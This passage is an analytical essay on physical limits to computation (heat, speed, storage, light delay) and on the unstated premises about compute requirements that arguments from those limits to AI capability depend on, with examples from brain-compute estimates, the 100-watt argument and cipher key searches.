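# Hidden Empirical Premises in Arguments from Physical Limits to AI Capability

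## What physical limits on computation say

The physics of computation studies what physical law allows a computer to do, including how much heat a calculation must release, how many steps a machine can take per second, and how much information a piece of matter can hold. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, published its best-known result in 1961. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have since used such results to argue about how capable machines could become. Some conclude that physics allows systems far beyond human ability, and others that it rules them out. Both groups start from the same few formulas, so it matters what the formulas mean and when they apply.

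Physics appeals to these writers partly because people usually argue about future technologies by analogy, inferring that a new case that shares some features with a known one will share a further feature too. For example, someone might argue that AI will take decades to raise productivity because steam power did, and both have uses across a whole economy. Such an inference is only as good as the link between the shared features and the projected one, and an opponent can reply that AI differs in exactly the respect that made steam slow. Comparisons with brains, nuclear weapons or earlier software face the same reply. Someone who distrusts all such precedents may turn to physics because a physical law applies to an advanced AI system whether or not it resembles earlier technology. Sandberg (1999) opens *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, a review of how physics would constrain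 very large computers, by saying that the constraints hold for intelligent beings "regardless of their motivations, culture or technology".

### Operations, erasures and FLOPs

A digital computer stores information as bits, each 0 or 1, and changes them with logic gates, small devices that each perform one logical operation. NOT turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0. AND takes two bits and gives 1 only if both are 1. With these and a gate that copies a bit, a machine can compute any function of bits. Physicists who state a limit in operations per second usually mean elementary steps like these.

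Erasing a bit sets it to a fixed value, say 0, whatever its value was before. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, call an operation logically irreversible if its input can't be worked out from its output. Erasure is logically irreversible because the original bit could have been 0 or 1. So is AND, because three different inputs give an output of 0. NOT is logically reversible because each output comes from only one input.

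AI developers measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), a larger unit than the gate operation. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on two floating-point numbers, which are stored as digits with an exponent, as in scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of FLOPs per second. A single FLOP takes many gate operations, and no constant of nature fixes how many. The number depends on the circuit and on the number format, since FP64 uses 64 bits for each number and FP4 uses only four. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Nvidia's B200 processor reaches about 4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule in FP16 and ten times as many in FP4, both of which are the vendor's peak figures.

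Most current AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training compute is the total number of operations used to produce a model, mostly to set those numbers, and is used once per model. Running compute is the number of operations the finished model uses each time it works. *Photons = Tokens* (2026), a paper on the physics and economics of AI, puts the running compute of a language model at around 10^12 operations (FLOP) per token, where a token is a word or part of a word. A thousand-token answer then takes about 10^15 FLOP, or roughly one second of work for an Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip, at its full rated speed.

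### Heat

By Landauer's limit, erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the absolute temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and ln 2 is about 0.69. At 300 K, a warm room, the minimum is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, so one joule is enough to erase at most 3.5 × 10^20 bits.

In their derivation, Bérut and colleagues model a memory as a particle that can sit in either of two wells, the left representing 0 and the right 1. Before erasure, both positions are equally likely, so the memory's entropy, a measure of how many arrangements a system could be in, is k ln 2. Afterwards the particle is certainly on the left and the entropy is zero. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total entropy to fall on average, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2 of entropy. At temperature T, that means absorbing at least kT ln 2 of heat, whatever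 the memory is made of.

Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), a funder's notes of an interview with a physicist at the Santa Fe Institute, lists three conditions for Landauer's limit: two possible states, equal probabilities, and a single reservoir that takes up the heat. Where these fail, a generalised bound applies, equal to kT multiplied by the drop in entropy (in natural units). A bit that is already 0 nine times out of ten has less than half the entropy of an unknown bit, so the minimum heat from erasing it is proportionally lower. Any heat the process wastes adds to this minimum. Cooling the memory lowers T, but a refrigerator must then pump the heat back up to room temperature, and even an ideal one needs enough work to bring the total back to the room-temperature figure.

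The limit applies only to operations that lose information. *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (Lloyd, 2000) notes that a one-to-one operation such as NOT has no minimum energy dissipation in principle, contrary to John von Neumann's speculation in the 1950s that every logical operation must dissipate kT ln 2. Designers of reversible computers hope to use this.

Physicists have tested Landauer's limit directly. Bérut and colleagues held a glass bead two micrometres wide in water, between two laser traps one micrometre apart. They lowered the barrier between the traps, pushed the bead towards the chosen side by moving the water cell, and raised the barrier again, repeating this a few hundred times for each setting. As the erasure got slower, the average heat approached kT ln 2 and levelled off there. *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014) reached the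 same bound by a method that avoids measuring such tiny amounts of heat, and Hong (2014), in *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits*, tested the principle in magnetic memory instead of with beads. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) presents these experiments as extra assurance, since it argues that the principle follows rigorously from statistical physics. However, *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025), a review, records continuing objections, including doubts about whether the principle holds where a memory and its surroundings share quantum correlations.

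A measurement below kT ln 2 need not contradict Landauer's limit. Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit*, stored a bit in the position of a vortex, a tiny whirl of current in a superconductor, at 4.2 K. They shook the vortex with a steady alternating force and measured work per cycle that in places fell below kT ln 2. The limit does not apply to these measurements because the shaking did not erase the bit. For a real erasure they had to rely on simulation, in which the energy required was within a factor of ten of the limit.

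### Speed

Quantum mechanics limits how fast anything can change. A measurement can tell two quantum states apart with certainty only if they are orthogonal, the quantum counterpart of being at right angles. Levitin and Toffoli (2009), in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics*, therefore take a change from one state to an orthogonal one as the elementary step of a computation. In 1998 Margolus and Levitin proved in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* that this step takes at least h/(4E), where h is Planck's constant (6.6 × 10^-34 joule-seconds) and E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible energy.

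Their proof takes a few lines. A quantum state is a sum of components, each with a definite energy and oscillating at a frequency proportional to that energy. The state becomes orthogonal to its starting point when the overlap between the two, a weighted sum of those oscillations, reaches zero. Low energy means slow oscillation, and an inequality for the cosine shows that the overlap cannot reach zero before a time h/4E has passed.

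A system can thus flip between two states at most 4E/h times a second, or about 6 × 10^33 times a second per joule. A system that runs through a long sequence of different states, as a computer does, can manage only half that rate, so Margolus and Levitin give 3 × 10^33 operations per second per joule. The energy in this limit is energy that the machine contains while it works and need not use up, whereas Landauer's limit is about heat that leaves the machine.

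Lloyd applied the two-state rate to one kilogram of matter, following earlier work such as Hans Bremermann's 1962 limit. He used E = mc² to convert the whole mass to 9 × 10^16 joules of energy, which gives 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Dividing the energy among more gates doesn't change the total, because each gate slows down as their number grows. Lloyd notes that a kilogram with all its mass turned into usable energy, and all its memory in use, would be a plasma at about a billion degrees. It would overheat if it made more than about one error in 10^10 operations, and even at that error rate it would have to take in and give off 4 × 10^26 watts, about the output of the Sun. For ordinary matter with one bit on each atomic nucleus, his estimate is 10^40 operations per second.

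The Margolus-Levitin limit is a theorem about isolated systems that follows from quantum mechanics and is as secure as that theory. Ness, Lam and colleagues (2021), in *Observing crossover between quantum speed limits*, tested it with single atoms in a trap made of light. They shifted the trap for one half of an atom's quantum state, left the other half in place as a reference, and let the two interfere to measure how far the state had moved. Across 34 settings, the more restrictive limit was usually an older one, due to Leonid Mandelstam and Igor Tamm, which depends on the spread of the energy instead of its average. In a few settings the Margolus-Levitin limit became the more restrictive one at later times, and the atoms broke neither. *Quantum highway* (2024) extended such tests to superconducting circuits with several interacting parts. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum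 speed limit* (2025) works out which systems can reach the limit and finds that their states must be of a very restricted kind. The experiments all involve minute energies, so Lloyd's figure for a kilogram applies the theorem far beyond anything tested in a laboratory.

### Storage and distance

Jacob Bekenstein's limit caps the information inside a sphere of radius R that contains energy E at 2πER/(ħc ln 2) bits, where ħ is h/2π and c is the speed of light. For one kilogram within a radius of ten centimetres, the formula Sandberg gives yields about 2.6 × 10^42 bits. The limit rests on theory alone. Lloyd estimates that a kilogram in a litre could store about 2 × 10^31 bits, which is far below it.

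Communication has a simpler limit. No signal travels faster than light, so a message between two parts of a machine a distance d apart takes at least d/c, or 3.3 nanoseconds per metre. This is a basic principle of relativity, supported by a century of experiments, and signals in real wires and nerve fibres are slower. The limit matters more as a machine gets larger or its parts get faster. In Lloyd's one-kilogram computer, a message takes around 10^10 times as long to cross the device as a bit takes to flip, so most of its parts would have to work without waiting for one another.

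### How far present chips are from the limits

The distance varies greatly from limit to limit. For heat, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, collected typical figures for energy use in chips made with CMOS, the silicon technology behind nearly all current processors. The last column shows their figures divided by the Landauer limit at 300 K.

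| Event in a chip | Energy (joules) | Multiple of kT ln 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Switching one logic gate | 10^-16 to 10^-13 | 3 × 10^4 to 3 × 10^7 |
| One FP16 operation | about 1.5 × 10^-13 | about 5 × 10^7 |
| Sending a bit across the chip | 6 × 10^-13 | 2 × 10^8 |
| Reading a bit from main memory | about 5 × 10^-12 | about 2 × 10^9 |

Estimates of the gap vary with the event and the hardware. *Photons = Tokens* puts gates at 10^3 to 10^6 times the limit, while Wolpert said in 2020 that silicon computers were seven or eight orders of magnitude (factors of ten) less efficient than the limit. Much of the spread comes from the energy used to move data, as the rows for moving data show. Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, likewise observed that chips spend more energy on communication than on computation. The gap is larger still for whole machines. TOP500's *Highlights*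 (2026), which accompanies a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, lists KAIROS in Toulouse as the most energy-efficient system of June 2026, at 73.28 billion FLOP per second per watt. That is 1.4 × 10^-11 joules for each FP64 operation, nearly five billion times kT ln 2, but this ratio overstates the waste because each operation involves many erasures.

An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s, some 35 orders of magnitude below the quantum limit Lloyd calculated for a kilogram of matter. Counting gate operations instead of FLOPs would close only a small part of the gap. Lloyd explains that ordinary computers leave nearly all their energy unused in the mass of their particles and use billions of electrons to store a single bit. The speed of light already constrains computing. Ho and colleagues point out that light travels 16 centimetres during one tick of the H100's clock. A signal therefore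 needs more than 600 ticks to cross a hall 100 metres long.

Other limits lie in between and are easy to confuse with the laws of physics. Markov sorts limits by level, from fundamental ones through those of materials, devices and circuits to those of whole systems. Ho and colleagues, for example, estimate that CMOS can become about two hundred times as efficient as the chips of 2023, but a different technology might exceed that limit. Even a limit based on physics can stop applying when engineers change the conditions it assumes. Markov recalls that the diffraction limit of optics should have made light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres too coarse to print transistors with 65-nanometre features, but manufacturers distorted the stencils to compensate for the blur and went on to print much smaller features. *Hempel's dilemma and the physics of computation* predicts that engineers will find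 no such way around the limits set by the speed of light, Boltzmann's constant and Planck's constant, so nobody will be able to build a computer faster than one that reaches them.

In Lloyd's formula, an operation is any change from one distinguishable state to another, whether or not it helps anyone calculate anything. He applies the formula even to two atomic nuclei colliding in an accelerator, and gets roughly 10^4 operations on 10^4 bits. Sandberg mentions "software limits", such as the complexity of a problem and the difficulty of writing efficient programs, but leaves them out of his review. Landauer's formula depends on temperature, Margolus and Levitin's on energy, Bekenstein's on energy and radius, and the light delay on distance, but none of them includes a term for the task being performed.

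## How a physical limit becomes a claim about capability

An argument from one of these formulas to a conclusion about AI compares two numbers. The compute budget, B, is the number of operations that a given amount of energy, mass and time allows, either by physical law or with particular hardware. The compute requirement, R, is the number of operations that a task needs. B can be calculated from physics, but a claim about R has to come from somewhere else. That claim is a bridging premise because it connects the budget to a conclusion about capability, and people often leave it unstated.

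Suppose someone says that no phone will ever match a human expert by running a program on its own chip, because a phone can draw only about five watts. In full, the argument goes like this:

1. A phone draws five watts.
2. At five watts, no computer can perform more than B operations per second.
3. No program can match a human expert with fewer than R operations per second.
4. R is larger than B.
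5. Therefore no phone will match a human expert.

The speaker has stated only the wattage and the conclusion. Anyone can measure the wattage. If each operation erases at least one bit, Landauer's limit puts B at about 1.7 × 10^21 operations per second at room temperature. At the peak efficiency of Nvidia's B200, five watts would allow only about 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s, but one chip's efficiency can't justify the word "ever". The claim about R covers every program that anybody could write, and no fact about phones or heat is evidence for or against it.

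### Four kinds of argument

Any task takes some minimum number of operations, whatever the method. Nobody knows that minimum for matching a human expert, so people use estimates that lie above or below it. A sufficient estimate is an amount of computation that is enough, though less might also be enough. A necessary estimate is an amount below which no method works.

In a study of how much computation would be enough to match the human brain, Open Philanthropy, the funder that interviewed Wolpert, uses a bridge to explain the difference between what is enough and what is required. Someone wants to build a bridge across a river and wonders whether they have enough bricks. They count the bricks in the only such bridge that exists and find 100,000. This shows that 100,000 bricks are enough, but not how few would do, so the count gives a builder with 60,000 bricks no reason to give up. Open Philanthropy's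 own conclusion is also about how much is enough. It estimates that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, if someone finds the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required below 10 per cent.

Which kind of estimate an argument needs depends on its conclusion.

| Conclusion | What the budget must be | What the bridging premise must supply |
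|---|---|---|
| AI cannot do X | a maximum for every machine in question | a necessary estimate above the budget |
| AI could do X | an amount that some machine can reach | a sufficient estimate below the budget, and a way to find the software |
| AI can go far beyond today | much more than today's systems use | a relation between added compute and added capability |
| AI will think N times faster | steps that take one Nth of the time | the serial depth of the task, for the machine and for the person |

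Physical limits work well in impossibility arguments for bounding the resources available, because they apply to every machine. It is harder to establish the minimum a capability requires, because that minimum has to hold even for methods nobody has thought of yet. Open Philanthropy remarks that it is generally easier to show that an amount is sufficient than that it is strictly required.

A physical limit gives much less support to a possibility argument. Lloyd's limit of 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second for a kilogram of matter is far above R, but that does not show that anyone can build a machine that reaches R. The arguer needs a speed that real hardware reaches, so Open Philanthropy compares its estimates with actual machines such as the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which runs at about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Developers must also train a neural network, which means running it many times.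 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, for example, trained on about five million games. A computer with enough FLOP/s to run a system with the abilities of a brain might therefore fall far short of what training one requires. It might also lack the memory or the data-transfer speed that the system needs.

A headroom argument starts from the gap between the computation used today and the physical limit. That gap is a ratio of operations, so it implies nothing about capability unless we also know how capability depends on computation. A program that already plays noughts and crosses perfectly would play no better with a billion times more compute. If instead each doubling of compute adds one equal step of ability, a billionfold increase adds about thirty steps, and whether that is a lot depends on the size of a step.

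Speed arguments usually start from the fact that electronic parts switch, or signals travel, much faster than anything in a nervous system. They omit serial depth, the number of steps that a machine must take one after another, however many processors it has. A task of 10^12 operations with a serial depth of 10^6 takes one second on a thousand processors that each perform 10^9 operations per second. A million processors finish it in a thousandth of a second, but a billion take just as long as a million, because the 10^6 consecutive steps alone take that long. Faster steps shorten the work, but a machine whose steps are N times faster than a person's finishes N times sooner only if it takes no more consecutive steps than the person does.

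### Supplying the missing premise fairly

A hidden premise is an unstated claim that an argument needs, along with its stated premises, to support its conclusion. Arguments commonly leave such premises out. In *The Problem of Missing Premisses*, Hitchcock reports that the conclusion followed logically from the stated premises in only 6 per cent of arguments sampled from scholarly books and 7.7 per cent of those sampled from callers to radio talk shows. The hard part is deciding which claim to add, because a critic who may add anything can make any argument look foolish.

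Burke's *Unstated Premises* (1985) builds on the philosopher Robert Ennis's distinction between assumptions that the arguer actually used and assumptions that the argument needs in order to be a good one. We identify the first kind by explaining the arguer's words from what we know about the arguer, and the second by looking for the strongest version of the argument. Burke separates both from the endless other things that must be true for an inference to be justified, such as that at least one inference exists. Govier, in *The Problem of Missing Premises*, reserves the term "missing premise" for claims that fill a gap between premises and conclusion. In the phone argument, the claim about R fills that gap, while the second law of thermodynamics and the meaning of "phone" are background.

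Many different claims could serve as the missing premise. The conditional "if a phone draws only five watts, no phone will match an expert" is always available. Burke calls this the reiterative candidate and points out that adding it never helps, because checking it means checking the original inference. The opposite extreme is a sweeping principle, such as "no machine can do what a person does on less power than the person uses". A pocket calculator is a counterexample, but the speaker may never have believed the principle. Govier warns against attributing an easily attacked generalisation to someone, and against improving their argument until it is no longer theirs.

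Under Burke's own policy, a claim added to an argument must be enough to support the inference, and the stated premises must still contribute to it. A critic should add such a claim only if they accept it themselves, and should otherwise criticise the inference as it stands. A critic of the phone argument would therefore say that the inference depends on a necessary estimate above B, which nobody has given a reason to believe, rather than attribute a false principle to the speaker.

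An arguer could fill the gap in the phone argument with a theory of expertise, a measurement of the brain or a theorem. Any premise that makes the conclusion follow and still relies on the five-watt figure has to imply that R is larger than B. Philosophers disagree about whether any particular unstated claim is ever strictly necessary to an argument, but their dispute matters little here. *Necessary Assumptions* (1999) defends criteria for finding such claims against Ennis and Stephen Norris, who had advised teachers not to ask for them.

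Hitchcock doubts that there is a gap. He observes that people who reason this way have no sense of having left anything out, and he prefers to treat the link as a rule that allows the step. His way of assessing the link is useful whether it is a rule or a missing premise. He replaces the argument's particulars with variables to get a general pattern, then asks whether that pattern holds in other cases, including imagined ones.

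### Varying the requirement

Most bridging premises contain a number that nobody knows well, here the requirement R. The natural test is to hold the physics fixed and vary R from the lowest to the highest value an informed person could defend. A possibility argument is safe if even the highest value is below the budget B, and an impossibility argument is safe if even the lowest value is above it. If B falls within the range, the conclusion depends on the choice of R. For the conclusion to be safe, the gap between B and the central estimate of R, in orders of magnitude, must exceed the uncertainty in R.

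A phone with the B200's efficiency would have a budget of 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s, and one claim is that it could run a program as capable as a brain. Open Philanthropy gives most weight to requirements between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s, based on estimates of the computation needed to model signals between brain cells. The phone has enough computing power at the bottom of that range but is short by a factor of fifty at 10^15. The claim fails the test, although quoting only the lowest figure could make it sound like a result about chips.

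A comparison with the brain should use the full range of estimates of the brain's compute, because a single method's range is usually too narrow. Fugaku's 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s exceeds everything in Open Philanthropy's favoured range, but other methods in the same study give figures from about 10^12 up to 10^21, and Fugaku falls short of the upper part of that. A hundred thousand H100 chips, at 10^15 FLOP/s each, would exceed all but the highest of these estimates. Lloyd's estimate for a kilogram of ordinary matter, 10^40 operations per second, is 19 orders of magnitude above the top figure, which leaves ample room for the many gate operations in a FLOP. The quantum speed limit therefore does not stop a kilogram of matter from matching a brain, though this doesn't show that anyone could build such a machine.

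Impossibility arguments do worse, and more neuroscience would not fix the problem. Any figure derived from how the brain works is a sufficient estimate, meaning an amount of computation that is enough for the task but may be more than it requires. Open Philanthropy notes that the smallest adequate amount could be lower than all of its estimates. The necessary amount could therefore be below 10^13 or even 10^12, and anyone arguing for a minimum has to base it on something other than the brain.

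Deriving R from physics as well doesn't remove the uncertainty. The brain uses about 20 watts, and Landauer's limit allows about 7 × 10^21 bit erasures per second on that power. If every FLOP erases several bits, an ideal computer running on 20 watts could perform about 10^21 FLOP/s, which suggests an upper bound on R. Open Philanthropy did not accept this as a clean bound, because the brain need not perform anything like a FLOP, and a system can in theory carry out long computations while erasing very few bits. It still thinks R is unlikely to exceed the bound, partly out of deference to the experts it consulted, whose view is also a bridging premise.

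The same test works when the missing quantity is a relation. For a headroom argument, the critic varies the gain from each tenfold increase in compute, and the plausible range may include a gain that shrinks towards zero. For a speed argument, the critic varies the number of consecutive steps the machine needs.

### Analogy, existence proof and induction

Many bridging premises come from a comparison with people or earlier machines. The comparison can work in three ways, one of which is analogy, where a familiar case is called the source and a new one the target. The philosopher Mary Hesse set out such arguments in two columns, one for each case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), she required that some similarities between the columns be observable, that the features within a column be causally linked, and that nobody have shown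 that the target lacks the source's essential features. Paul Bartha, who wrote the entry, thinks the demand for observable similarities is too strict, since mathematicians reason by analogy without any. He instead requires a clear connection within the source between the shared features and the one to carry over, and no critical difference that would stop the same connection from holding in the target.

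Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, denies that any general rule separates good analogies from bad ones. He holds that an analogy is supported by a particular fact that covers both cases, and that we strengthen the inference by investigating that fact. His example is Galileo, who saw bright points on the dark part of the Moon, just ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight. They grew and merged with the lit part, as mountain tops on Earth do at sunrise, and Galileo concluded that the Moon has mountains up to four miles high. Norton argues that Galileo didn't need the Earth for the comparison and could equally have pointed to a head turning in lantern light, where the tip of the nose lights up before the rest of the face. The inference worked because the Moon belongs to the class of bodies that cast shadows in straight rays of light. Bartha (2020), responding to Norton, agrees that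 there is no universal formal scheme for analogies.

An existence proof infers that something is possible because an actual system does it. If a bridge of 100,000 bricks stands, such bridges are possible. The inference is deductive and doesn't require other bridges to resemble that one. But it shows only that some system can do the thing, and leaves open whether a particular different system can, or whether anyone will build one.

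Induction draws conclusions about unobserved cases from observed ones. It usually takes many cases, though the philosopher Nancy Cartwright argues, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, that one careful experiment can suffice when the background knowledge is secure. A chemist who measures the melting point of one pure sample can reasonably expect the next pure sample of that substance to melt at the same temperature. For human-level general intelligence, there is only one thoroughly studied kind of system and no comparable background theory.

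### The 100-watt argument

The clearest existence proof in this debate concerns power. *Won't we run out of data before AI goes all the way* is part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. The supplement addresses whether AI developers will run out of electricity by noting that humans run on about 100 watts. It says this proves there is "no fundamental obstacle to general intelligences" that use about as much power as a large light bulb. A note explains that resting metabolism takes about one watt per kilogram of body weight, or 60 to 80 watts for a person, and that physical activity brings the total to about 100.

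This argument has an advantage over nearly every other in this area because it does not depend on a count of operations. Yudkowsky and Soares state the requirement in watts, which physiologists can measure, so the uncertainty between 10^12 and 10^21 FLOP/s does not affect it. The 100-watt figure also overstates the brain's power use, since most of that power goes to the rest of the body.

The argument so far does not depend on machines resembling brains, because it shows only that the laws of nature allow general intelligence on 100 watts, since people run on about that much. Applying it to AI requires the further premise that a manufactured system could do the same work on a similar amount of power. That premise is hard to deny for a close copy of a brain in the same materials, but no AI company is building one. For silicon chips it is a substantial claim. Even if a chip-based system needed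 a million times as much power as a person to do the same work, it would draw 100 megawatts, which a large industrial site can obtain. At ten million times, it would draw a gigawatt, about the output of one large nuclear reactor. Power would therefore not rule out human-level AI even if chips were this inefficient, but such systems would be too expensive to run by the million.

The existence proof is not enough to support the supplement's answer, since developers could run out of electricity before they build something that is possible. The supplement therefore also cites trends. Leading AI hardware has become 40 per cent more energy-efficient each year, and by one estimate the compute needed for a set level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. Together these trends would cut the energy for a fixed performance about fourfold a year. The supplement also cites humanity's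 record of achieving what it knows to be possible. These are inductions, and they could fail even if the claim about 100 watts is true. A human being's power use also gives no evidence about how much power an intelligence well beyond the human level would need.

### Arguments from the brain's operations

The 100-watt argument resembles two others that start from the brain. In one, the brain does 10^15 FLOP/s, so a machine must do as much to match it. The figure is Open Philanthropy's estimate of how much computation would be enough, so it doesn't show that a machine needs that much. The premise is also loose, because brains don't perform floating-point operations. Open Philanthropy compares asking for the brain's "equivalent" in FLOP/s to asking how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge, which has no answer until someone says what the bricks are for.

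Hitchcock's test replaces the particulars of an argument with variables. Here the resulting pattern is that any system matching another at a task must perform at least as many operations. Multiplication is a counterexample. A person takes several minutes to multiply two ten-digit numbers on paper. At 10^15 FLOP/s, five minutes of brain activity comes to 3 × 10^17 operations, while a processor does the multiplication with one instruction. A defender can restrict the pattern to tasks like seeing and planning, which evolution has had a very long time to make efficient in brains. This argument is better, but it still assumes that evolution came close to the most efficient method. Open Philanthropy doubts this because evolution had to keep the brain small, fed and able to grow from a limited genome, and could not redesign it from scratch. Its study finds the case for lower computing requirements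 more convincing than the case for higher ones, but considers the science far from settled.

The other argument is that people learn what they know with about 10^24 FLOP, so a machine will too. The figure is 10^15 FLOP/s multiplied by the 10^9 seconds in about thirty years. This argument requires the machine to resemble a person in how it learns as well as in what it can do, and the comparison meets Hesse's conditions poorly. Brains and neural networks are causally similar in that both learn by changing the strength of connections. But a child starts with a brain that evolution has shaped, whereas developers usually start a neural network from random numbers. If much of a person's ability to learn quickly comes from that inheritance, the difference is essential. The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book says that humans use data much more efficiently than AIs do, and concludes only that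 better data efficiency is possible in principle. As an existence proof, the argument likewise supports only the weaker conclusion that some learner with the right starting point can reach adult competence with that much computation. Saying that a machine will do so also assumes that developers will find such a learner, or that their existing methods are as good as one.

### Are these arguments analogies?

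People who argue from physics often say that they are not using analogies, and Norton's reading of Galileo best supports this view. The brain and the chip are both physical systems, and erasing a bit produces the same heat in a neuron as in a transistor. Calculating what either can do on 100 watts means placing both in one class and applying the laws of that class. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes the related logical point that once an arguer states a generalisation that covers the target, the source is no longer needed, because the conclusion follows from the generalisation and the facts about the target. On this view, using the brain to measure what matter can do at a certain power is no more an analogy than load-testing a bridge to measure what bricks can do.

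The case for calling these arguments analogies in disguise begins with their lack of a general law like the one Galileo used. He knew that light travels in straight lines, which applied to every opaque body, and he could derive his conclusion from that by geometry. No such law connects joules or operations to the ability to do a scientist's job. For the full range of human abilities, the generalisation about R comes only from the brain, so to say that everything else with those abilities will need a similar amount is to say that everything else is like the brain. Adding a general rule to turn the analogy into a deduction achieves little, as the Encyclopedia observes, because the rule is at least as hard to justify as the analogy.

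Govier adds a caution for critics who take this second view. If someone offered the comparison with the brain as an analogy, refuting a universal rule that the critic supplied does not show that the analogy was bad. A forecaster who says that 10^24 FLOP is one reasonable guess, because people manage with that much, has not claimed that every learner needs it. The example of multiplication on paper therefore does not refute the forecaster, and a critic would have to show that the comparison is weak evidence.

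Neither side is right about all three arguments. The claim that some physical system can be generally intelligent on 100 watts is a deduction from a measurement, not an analogy. The claims that a machine must use 10^15 FLOP/s, or will learn with 10^24, rest on similarity to the brain. The step from a person on 100 watts to a machine on an affordable amount of power lies between them, and the more inefficiency it allows for, the less similarity it needs. If the machine can be ten million times less efficient than a brain, a critic would have to explain why silicon should be even worse than that. The claim that a machine must use 10^15 FLOP/s has no such margin, because one method that uses less compute would refute it. Defending it requires showing that no possible method uses less, which mathematics can do for some tasks but closer study of the brain cannot.

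## What can be proved about a task without measuring anything

Mathematicians can sometimes prove how many steps a task needs, and such a proof covers every method, including those nobody has thought of. Consider finding the largest of n different numbers by comparing them two at a time. Every number except the largest must lose at least one comparison, because a number that has never lost might be the largest. Each comparison has one loser, so the search needs at least n − 1 comparisons. Combined with Landauer's limit, this gives an argument from physics that requires no measurement of brains or machines. A computer at 300 K that erases one bit per comparison must release at least about 3 × 10^-9 joules to find the largest of a trillion numbers. This conclusion is secure but useless, because real computers use vastly more energy. To rule out anything interesting, the argument needs a very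 large proven requirement.

### Trying every key

Ciphers look like the best place to find a task that physical limits make infeasible. A cipher scrambles a message using a secret string of bits called a key, and anyone who intercepts the message can try keys until readable text appears. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, or about 3.4 × 10^38. If a computer at 300 K erases one bit for each key, trying them all releases about 10^18 joules of heat. That is about 270 terawatt-hours, a year's output from about thirty large nuclear reactors. For a 256-bit key, the heat comes to about 3 × 10^56 joules. The Sun would take more than 10^22 years to radiate that much, and the universe is about 1.4 × 10^10 years old.

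Most of the assumptions in this calculation hardly matter. Testing a key takes thousands of gate operations, which makes the search harder, and on average the key turns up halfway through, which halves the work. A computer in deep space at 3 K would release a hundredth of the heat, but searching for the 256-bit key would still take as much energy as the Sun emits in 10^20 years. The only assumption that matters much is that testing a key erases bits. A reversible computer could in principle test keys without erasing anything, so the heat limit would not apply to it, though nobody has built one that could attempt such a search.

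The calculation gives the resources needed to try every key, but the conclusion is about the resources needed to read the message. To get from one to the other, the arguer has to assume that no method needs fewer resources than trying every key.

Quantum computers are a direct test of that assumption. In 1996 Lov Grover published a quantum method that finds one marked item among N in roughly √N steps. It would find a 256-bit key in about 2^128 steps and a 128-bit key in about 2^64. At one erasure per step, the minimum heat for the 128-bit key falls from 270 terawatt-hours to a twentieth of a joule. The minimum heat per erasure is the same in both figures, and only the number of steps differs. A real quantum computer would use far more energy, because each step means running the whole cipher on delicate hardware that needs constant error correction, and no existing machine comes close to doing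 this.

Mathematicians have also proved that a quantum method that can only test candidates needs at least roughly √N tests. This lower bound rests on proof alone, but it doesn't cover real ciphers, because an attacker can do more than test candidates. The design of a modern cipher is public, and its structure may allow a shortcut.

The cipher in newspaper puzzles replaces each letter with another. It has 26 × 25 × ... × 1 keys, about 4 × 10^26, and a computer testing a billion a second would need roughly the age of the universe to try them all. People solve these puzzles with a pencil, because the most common letter in English is E and whatever replaces it will be common too. Professional ciphers have had similar weaknesses. DES, for many years the US government's standard cipher, has 2^56 keys, and in 1994 the cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui recovered one by statistical analysis of 2^43 blocks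 of text and their encrypted versions. Cryptographers trust today's best ciphers because many skilled people have looked for shortcuts and found none that helps much. Those failed attempts are good evidence, but they mean that even here, estimates of the computation needed to break a cipher depend partly on experience.

Attackers can also avoid the search and read the message with far fewer than 2^128 operations. Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* lists US National Security Agency methods revealed by Edward Snowden's leaks, such as intercepting computers in the mail to install hidden hardware, planting weaknesses in commercial software, and stealing keys or demanding them by subpoena.

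### Bremermann's limit

Hans-Joachim Bremermann, a mathematician at Berkeley, applied the same reasoning to AI in the field's early years. He proposed in *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination* (1962) that no computer or living thing can process more than 2 × 10^47 bits per second per gram of its mass. He counted a bit as processed whenever it travelled along a channel inside the machine, for example from the memory to the arithmetic unit, and included the power supply in the mass.

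Bremermann's derivation starts from the fact that a machine has to represent information physically, for instance by the energy of some part. Suppose the machine has total energy E and can tell two energies apart only if they differ by at least ΔE. It stores the most information by dividing its energy among E/ΔE parts, each of which stores one bit by either holding ΔE or not. Bremermann then used Heisenberg's uncertainty principle in the form ΔE × Δt ≥ h, where Δt is the time a measurement takes. A smaller ΔE lets the machine store more bits but makes them take proportionally longer to read, so it can read at most E/h bits per second whatever the value of ΔE. Setting E equal to mc² gives about 1.4 × 10^47 bits per second for one gram, which he rounded up.

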